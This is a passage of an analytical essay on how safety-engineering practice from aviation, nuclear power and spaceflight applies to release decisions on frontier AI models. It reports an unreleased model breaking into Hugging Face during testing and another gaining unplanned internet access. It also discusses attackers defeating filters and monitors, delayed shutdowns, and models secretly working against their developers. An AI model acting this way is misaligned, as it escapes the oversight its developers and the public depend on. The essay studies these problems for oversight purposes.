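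Other results are evidence against it. No report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated one, which suggests that expertise still helped. The graders also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited only loosely relevant literature and overestimated how new a minor variation was. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered.

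The finding therefore rests on weaknesses that experts saw in the model's work. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Mythos 5.1, listing weak ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch. This is sensible, because a team that can't spot such mistakes would still need a specialist. But it is a matter of opinion how much weakness is enough to keep a model below the threshold, and the experts don't always agree. When three chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero.

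The results of an exercise with Mythos 5.1 could be read in different ways. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which submissions came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of specialist expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

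The result is weaker evidence of replacing scarce talent than it may seem, because the specialists in the exercise had ordinary doctorates, while the threshold is about the handful of people in the world with the scarcest talent. The exercise also had only five teams. Anthropic could reasonably decide that the threshold was still some way off, but a more cautious company could have decided from the same result that it could no longer rule out having reached it.

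The estimates of time saved also have a weakness, because the participants and graders were guessing what would have happened without the model. To measure the time saved, Anthropic would need similar teams to attempt the same tasks without the model, which would be slow and expensive to repeat for every release.

### What the critics wanted instead

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and he thinks most such decisions turn out well. He objected that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", and he wanted to know what result would have crossed the threshold. Each new model does modestly better than the last, and one will eventually overcome the remaining weaknesses. He isn't convinced that these exercises would identify that model in advance. The Shuttle's engineers had the same difficulty with O-ring damage.

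The *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of the determination depended on the exercises with human testers. It noted that the newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May 2026. Automated tests would be easier to repeat and to compare between models, but the trouble with the DNA screening test suggests they would still require judgement.

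*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* offers another criticism, pointing out that Anthropic added protections against new weapons to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in June, even though it found that the models fell short of the higher threshold. It did so again with Mythos 5.1. Many real decisions therefore involve cases that the thresholds don't cover. The paper proposes keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model has reduced.

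This would be closer to the "line in the sand" that Hayes's shift managers drew before a problem got worse. It would also help outsiders see how close a model is to a threshold. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic said its finding on the higher threshold was a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. A reader could tell that the model was getting closer, but not how close it was. But the early safeguards make a mistaken finding less dangerous than if protection began only at the threshold.

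### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic has another threshold for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields, including AI, where fast progress could threaten international security. The company gave two reasons for finding that Mythos 5.1 hadn't crossed this threshold: AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress, and the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones.

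The doubling threshold should be easier to apply than the biology threshold because it is a number, but someone still has to estimate how fast the research would have gone without AI. In September the evaluation group METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. It based this mainly on one test of training a small language model quickly and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

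METR then made a fuller assessment using much more internal information, and published it four days before the release. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He disputes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

If Anthropic used the same criterion as for Mythos 5.1, the estimate was inconclusive, because its central figure is just under 2 and its range extends well above that. The decision then depends on how the company handles uncertainty. For the lower biology threshold, Anthropic treated a model that might have crossed it as one that had. Applying that rule here would probably have led to the opposite finding, unless the second reason, that the model can't replace senior researchers, is enough by itself.

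Anthropic has also surveyed its own staff. Its April 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, included the results in the evaluation of automated research. The September card has no separate survey section and relies on examples of where the model fell short of human researchers, measures of the pace of research, the trend in capability scores and METR's tests.

A survey is a reasonable way to collect this evidence, because researchers who use a model every day know more about its failings than tests can reveal. The result is still expert judgement, even when the company reports it as a count. The answers depend on which employees the company asks and how they interpret "replace a researcher", much as the ammonia teams' results depended on how they interpreted "catastrophic rupture".

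### OpenAI's pauses and the move to safety cases

OpenAI changed its procedures in 2026 after unreleased models caused trouble. During testing, one of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI had therefore decided how closely to watch the model by guessing at the abilities that the testing was supposed to establish.

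In August OpenAI announced it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results, for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. New monitoring software now checks everything the most capable models produce during reinforcement learning. The software is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20 percent to the computing needed.

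The other reason for the rewrite was a new model, Astra. OpenAI first thought that Astra might reach its highest threshold for cybersecurity, Critical. After more tests, it concluded that Astra did, and announced this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. Under the framework, a Critical model needs safeguards while still in development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

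Later that month a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. Ideally these would be safety cases like those in nuclear power. The company called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

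OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the resulting arrangement in three stages:

1. **Research.** Models train in an isolated environment without live internet access. Staff can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.
2. **Internal deployment.** OpenAI reviews a model before its own employees use it, tests whether it behaves as intended, and monitors it closely.
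3. **External deployment.** Another review comes before release to customers, with safeguards against misuse as well as against the model's own misbehaviour.

The reviews turn one release decision into several. This is a sensible response to the incidents, since both happened before any customer had used the model. Unlike an airliner still being designed, a model in training can already do harm by attacking other people's computers. Training has therefore become more like running a reactor, where somebody has to keep deciding whether to continue. The harder part will be stopping a run that has already cost a lot of money when the evidence of danger is unclear. OpenAI has now paused training more than once, which is better evidence of its willingness to stop than a written promise would be.

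### What outsiders have been able to check

Most of the public evidence about these decisions comes from the companies. System cards can contain a lot of unflattering detail, as Anthropic's does. But the people who write them and choose what to include work for the company that wants to release the model.

METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 is more independent, though not completely. METR worked without payment and wrote the first draft of its summary for the system card. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR disclosed all of this and published its later, more detailed assessment separately.

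Former employees are another source of evidence. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. This is one person's view, but Robinson saw how OpenAI prepared its safety reports much more closely than anyone who only reads them. OpenAI's pauses support its claim that it slows down, but they don't resolve the complaint about culture, which depends on what happens when an employee objects.

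OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations that will examine the company's models and safeguards from inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols for these assessments cover discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors could learn things that a system card is unlikely to reveal, such as whether technical staff and managers disagreed.

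If researchers studied the Mythos 5.2 finding the way Vaughan studied the Challenger launch, they would establish who thought the model had crossed the threshold, what the Responsible Scaling Officer asked them, and whether anybody changed their mind. They would also need to study routine releases.

### When the US government steps in

The US government gained a role in release decisions in 2026. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not impose any licensing requirement.

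A US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. More than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos while the public was still waiting for Fable, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

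The blog called the result an "ad hoc licensing regime". In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) also described it as a licensing system in practice. That seems right in one respect, because a developer that has seen the government force a competitor to withdraw two models has a strong reason to cooperate with a "voluntary" review. But under a licensing system, applicants normally also know what they have to show and can challenge the decision.

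Export controls are also an awkward tool for this purpose. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that they have worked much less well for software and data than for physical goods. Export controls restrict who gets a product and where it goes, while release reviewers have to consider whether the product is safe enough for anyone to use.

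The government's involvement gives somebody outside the company the power to block a release, which neither METR nor OpenAI's embedded assessors have. How well officials use that power is much harder to judge. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. GAO could check the Davis-Besse decision against the NRC's own limits, but without published criteria, outsiders can't check the government's decisions to hold back AI models or let them through.

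## Which practices carry over to frontier AI

Engineers in the older industries developed their practices under conditions that frontier AI only partly shares. A practice may depend on prompt feedback about decisions, designs that change slowly, causes of failure that people understand, reviewers with the authority to refuse, or shared records of what went wrong. None of the older industries had all five. The Shuttle flew too seldom to build up a long record, and nobody can check the calculated meltdown rate of a new reactor. So a practice may still carry over when a condition is missing, but the part that relies on that condition deserves less trust.

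### First impressions in 2022

Before today's models existed, researchers were already asking whether these methods suit machine learning. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining FMEA, with a car tyre as the example, and another five explaining System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), with a surgical technique as the example. STPA looks for hazards in how people and machines direct one another, not only in parts that break. The participants then discussed each method for about ten minutes and talked through how they would apply it to a system they knew.

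They agreed strongly that both methods would bring useful structure to their work. But one research scientist pointed out that a large model has no clear boundaries between its functions, which makes it hard to list them part by part, as an FMEA requires. Others asked how either method would work for a general-purpose language model with no defined use. They also doubted that their employers would adopt the methods, since companies reward product teams for launching products. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

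These were the first impressions of people without training in safety engineering, and nobody carried out a full analysis. An earlier study with eight participants was more pessimistic, concluding that existing hazard analysis tools couldn't readily support machine learning. The safety engineers surveyed in 2017 had also rated their methods lowest for AI. Still, some of the obstacles raised in the interviews, such as what a company rewards, are within the company's control, while others, such as a language model's lack of separable parts, come from the technology itself.

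### Feedback within days, but not about the worst harms

Developers can find out quickly whether a model refuses a dangerous request. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes an example. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, and OpenAI released it on 17 November. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings four days after getting access, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

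Versions with all the production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the problem would have reached customers only if the filters had also failed. The nuclear shift managers Hayes studied would have recognised it as a lost barrier. OpenAI restored the barrier without having to estimate the probability of an attack.

Feedback on real consequences is much poorer in frontier AI. A research associate interviewed by Rismani and colleagues complained of lacking a fast, hard feedback loop and of not knowing what difference one project made to society. If a would-be attacker gives up because a model won't help, the developer may never find out, just as a company that replaces a pipe never learns whether the old one would have cracked.

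So Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold for some judgements about AI and not for others. People who regularly try to get round a model's safeguards see at once whether each attempt worked, so their sense that a safeguard is weak deserves attention. They get no such practice at estimating how often a released model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack. Staff can also set limits in advance, like a shift manager's "line in the sand", because they can use fast tests to measure whether a model has reached them.

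### Forecasts of what the next model can do

Developers have to arrange security and monitoring before they know exactly how capable a model will be, so they also need forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

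| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like those with a $1 million Millennium Prize | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently in September 2026 |

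Todd had expected faster progress than most people on the first two questions. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also overlooked that on a steady exponential trend, going from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as going from 10 to 20. Prompt feedback makes it possible to learn from such mistakes. Todd had corrected both by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

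His scoring may make forecasting look worse than it is, because he chose which forecasts to review and some other groups did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey in which the median forecast on FrontierMath for the end of 2025 was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasts for two other tests were also fairly close. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. One test is weak evidence of a pattern, but developers set capability thresholds for hacking, and OpenAI underestimated the model that later broke into Hugging Face.

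The ranges that people give are also too narrow. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini describes asking his website's readers for ranges they were 90 percent sure contained the answer. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them. He could therefore show, two years before the question was due to be settled, that the group was overconfident. The other questions showed the same pattern.

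Averaging more opinions won't remove an error that most forecasters share. Developers would do better to choose safeguards for a model somewhat stronger than the one they expect. That costs money if the model turns out weaker, but they can relax the safeguards once tests confirm that it is.

### A record that starts again with each model

AI developers could build up service experience far faster than airlines. A model that handled 100 million conversations a day would reach three billion in a month. If a particular failure never occurred in those conversations, the 3/n rule would put its rate below about one in a billion conversations. A fleet of 1,000 airliners would need a thousand years to establish the same bound per flight hour.

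But this works only if someone would notice the failure, and subtly wrong safety advice from a model may go unnoticed. Ordinary users are also a poor sample of attackers, who look for requests that work. The count starts again when the developer replaces the model, unless there is good reason to think the new model behaves like the old one.

The GPT-6.2 tests show how risky it is to assume that a new version will behave like earlier ones. SecureBio notes that earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused the screening requests even with the separate filters off. Anyone relying on that record would have expected the new version to refuse too. An aircraft engineer can often point to the parts that changed and argue that the others will behave as before, but a developer who trains a model further can't trace the effects this way and has to repeat the tests.

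The arrangements around a model usually change more slowly than the model itself. A company may keep the same monitoring software, access rules and shutdown procedure through several models, so a lesson about who can order a shutdown at night could stay useful for years.

### Hazard analysis of the system around the model

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to those surrounding arrangements. His example is a company that lets an AI agent work on its research code and doesn't know whether the agent can be trusted. Other models and a human auditor check the agent's work. The analysis has four stages:

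1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius concentrated on one of 18 hazards, the agent sending secret data outside the company.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For every instruction, ask whether it could be dangerous if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it in the wrong situation, if it comes too late or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or not long enough.
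4. Work out what could cause each of these.

One of the instructions is to shut the agent down. In the third stage, analysts find that staff might delay the shutdown after the agent has tried to send data out, and in the fourth they look for reasons why. OpenAI's 35-second limit for halting a job doesn't cover the time people spend deciding whether to give the order. The human auditor might also approve work that should have been stopped. An FMEA of the software could easily miss both problems, since no component has broken.

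Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured discussion may miss. His example makes this plausible, but one analyst's work on one scenario can't show how much more STPA finds than a good workshop would. He also cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of an online service. Finding the defects they identified earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging for the use of STPA on large software systems, though engineers find causes more easily when they already know what went wrong.

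A fair test would give several teams the same AI system, have half of them use STPA, and compare each team's list of hazards with problems planted in the design. The hospital and ammonia exercises suggest that the lists would differ even between teams using the same method.

### Probabilities without separable parts

Probabilistic risk assessment depends heavily on understanding what causes failures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the usual version fits AI badly. Engineers can divide a power network into generators, lines and breakers, measure how often each fails and combine the rates, but they can't divide a neural network this way. An AI system may also fail in a way that nobody included in the analysis.

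Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 100, and a separate monitor misses one in 100 of those that get through. A fault tree would put the chance that both miss a request at one in 10,000. But unlike equipment such as a coolant pump, a determined user can search for weaknesses in the safety system. A user who rewords the request 10,000 times with an automatic tool has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, even if the attempts are independent. The chance is higher if the filter and the monitor are similar models with the same blind spot.

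Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method for frontier AI. Assessors work through a list of the model's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They rate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions in a workbook, which combines the results into a report card.

The written assumptions are probably the most valuable part, because a later reviewer can see which ones have stopped being true. The combined score is harder to trust. A band covering a factor of ten may be too narrow, since the ammonia teams differed by factors of hundreds or thousands on some accidents, even though they were assessing physical equipment such as pipes and tanks. The paper doesn't compare how different assessors would use its framework and tool. If several teams filled in the workbook separately for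 the same model, the spread between their answers would show how wide the bands should be.

### Asking a panel about misuse

Other researchers have used panels of experts to connect test scores to harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used a panel of nine cybersecurity experts, chosen for convenience. It broke an attack into "risk factors", such as the chance that one of its stages succeeds. The experts estimated each factor for AI models able to complete tasks at several levels of difficulty in a standard test. For each level, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the true value lay between those two, and their reasons.

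For one kind of ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels, which meant 50 sets of estimates, or 200 numbers. The experts then gave a second, final round of estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains the protocol they followed, called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts see and discuss one another's first answers before revising their own, and the analyst combines only the revised answers. The methodology also uses language models as simulated experts in a separate exercise.

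This is better than reading a high test score as "dangerous" and a low one as "safe", because someone has to say how a skill would change an attack. But it doesn't show that the estimates are right. Nine experts picked for convenience may share a view of how criminals work, and 200 numbers are a lot to consider carefully. The simulated experts are cheaper and don't get tired, but models trained on much the same text could agree closely and all be wrong.

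Panels on AI have one advantage over panels on reactors in that many related questions are answered within months. Researchers could ask the same experts to predict the results of upcoming tests or experiments, and score their predictions as Cooke does. A bad score would be a reason to widen an expert's ranges, though a good score wouldn't prove that the expert understands criminals, as Bolger and Rowe would object.

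### How often safety researchers agree

Panels also depend on experts being able to recognise good safety work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this while building a benchmark for AI models. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals for experiments, all written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark's makers then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair:

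| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Chance agreement would be 50 percent. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, but it seems to have made strong confidence a better sign of agreement. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion were made with strong confidence.

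The benchmark's 92 pairs come from this more reliable part of the data. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They included pairs of proposals written for different questions. They estimate that other researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77 percent of the time. The best AI model they tested in August matched the labels 60 percent of the time.

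So the 77 percent figure covers only clear cases, and its margin of error is at least nine points. Agreement on the other pairs may have been low partly because the proposals were about equal in quality, so neither choice was better. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the researchers could also have agreed on a proposal that would have failed. But a close release decision resembles the pairs that the benchmark left out. A developer that wants to know whether a safety plan is good enough should ask several respected researchers separately, before they discuss it with each other, because a second researcher might well answer differently from the first.

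### Extinction estimates and public policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI. There are no similar past cases to estimate from and, unlike with asteroid impacts, no reliable theory to calculate from. The third way is to rely on personal judgement, which people might accept from a forecaster with a good record, but success at forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

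In a 2022 tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring can't expose forecasters who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1 percent. They calculate that showing which is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another, if the events are spread evenly across all probabilities.

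This part of the argument is too strong. In the example, only about one event in 100 has a true probability below 1 percent, so nearly all the forecasts are useless for the comparison. If none of 300 unrelated events that a forecaster rated at 1 percent happens, the 3/n rule already suggests that 1 percent was too high. Testing forecasters on rare events is slow but possible. The lack of similar cases is a much better objection, because a forecaster who passed this test with earthquakes and bank failures might still know nothing useful about AI.

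The objection fits Rae and Alexander's conclusion that forecasting expertise is weakest where there is little relevant history and people don't understand the causes well.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't show that the risk of extinction is small, since a low estimate has no better foundation than a high one. They limit the argument to governments, which must justify costly restrictions to people who disagree, and they accept that forecasts may help companies. Governments can require safeguards without knowing the probability of extinction, just as the FAA can regulate evacuation equipment without knowing the probability of an evacuation. For example, a regulator could require a developer to show that it can stop a model quickly.

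### Reviewers who can refuse

OpenAI fixed the gap that SecureBio found, but it could have released the model without doing so. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. An outside tester in that position can inform a company's decision, and perhaps embarrass the company if it ignores the result, but can't make the company delay a release. Some of those interviewed in 2022 said that a company's own assessment team might also have no power to act on what it found.

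A government or company can create independent authority, unlike a long service record. Supporters of safety cases want to require developers to persuade someone that a model is acceptably safe, so that doubt counts against release. Mylius adds that a safety case can't give high assurance without a systematic search for hazards. He found that developers' published frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method.

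Sceptics answer that nobody knows enough to write a convincing case. Greenblatt, whom Mylius cites, thinks companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases because it is too hard to secure a model against theft and to rule out that it is secretly working against its developer. The easiest safety case to defend is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Developers lose that argument as models improve, and OpenAI can no longer use it for Astra's hacking skills. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will hold against people, and possibly a model, trying to defeat them.

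Both sides have a point, and they partly mean different things by a safety case. A safety case claiming that a catastrophe would happen less than once in a million years would be worth very little. A more modest one could state which safeguards a release depends on, how testers tried to break them, and what finding would make the company withdraw the model, and a reviewer could check those claims. The Nimrod review is a warning that people can still fill in such a document without thinking, particularly if they already expect to approve the release.

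A reviewer also needs enough knowledge to disagree. The FAA delegated most heavily in the areas it least understood, and NASA's engineers knew too little about Starliner to judge it properly. An AI regulator whose staff needed the developer to explain every test would have legal authority but little independence. Published criteria also matter, as the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two models showed.

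### Reporting and sharing incidents

California and the European Union now require developers to report some incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office must publish a yearly summary that doesn't name companies, but only from 2027, so outsiders have yet to see what the system collects.

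The law's definition leaves out many near misses. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception to the injury requirement is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not qualify. Airlines have the opposite problem of more near misses than they can investigate, but an industry with few accidents to learn from needs to study incidents that injure nobody.

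The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which may hurt nobody, and allows five days to report them.

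Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor rely largely on news reports. They are useful for harms that the public notices, but they are unlikely to include an incident during training unless the company discloses it. Companies also exchange information privately. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

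None of these arrangements obliges one company to act on another's incident, as INPO obliges nuclear plants to do. NASA's database was neglected, which tends to happen when nobody checks that people use the lessons they are sent. AI developers use similar training methods, so the cause of a fault at one company may well exist at the others. A useful report would describe that cause and how to test for it, and the receiving company would have to run the test and reply. Competition and secrecy will make this harder for AI companies than it was for nuclear plants, which don't lose customers by sharing their repairs with other plants.

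### Sorting the practices

The practices fall into three groups according to how much of their foundation exists for frontier AI:

| Practice | What frontier AI has or lacks |
|---|---|
| **Can transfer now** | |
| Limits set before a test or training run | Tests quick enough to show when a model reaches them |
| Hazard analysis of staff, monitors and access rules | Arrangements that people can draw and question |
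| Formal dissent, with reasons on file | Needs only the company's willingness |
| Reports of incidents and near misses | Legal duties exist, but need wider definitions and follow-up |
| **Need changes** | |
| Safety cases | Must cover one version of a model and its safeguards, and lapse when either changes |
| Independent approval | Needs published criteria and reviewers with enough access and knowledge |
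| Structured expert panels | Need test questions that get an answer soon |
| Reuse of earlier analyses | Needs fresh tests of the model, since nobody can trace what a change affects |
| **Lack their foundation** | |
| Credit for the safe record of earlier models | Models change too much and too often |
| Accident probabilities to compare with a target such as 10⁻⁹ | No separable parts with known failure rates, and adversaries who adapt |
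| Extinction probabilities as a basis for policy | No similar cases, no reliable theory and no relevant record of forecasting skill |

People who accept this sorting can still disagree about what to do. Nobody can demonstrate the safety of a frontier model to the standard of an airliner. Some will conclude that requiring approval would therefore stop useful products for the sake of paperwork, and others that developers should slow down until they can show more. More hazard analysis won't settle this, because the disagreement is over who should bear the consequences of this uncertainty. The older industries answered that question differently depending on how bad the accident would be and how easily they could wait. NASA brought Starliner home empty because its crew had another way back. A developer that can keep selling its current model while it studies the next one is in a similar position,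 although its competitors may not wait.
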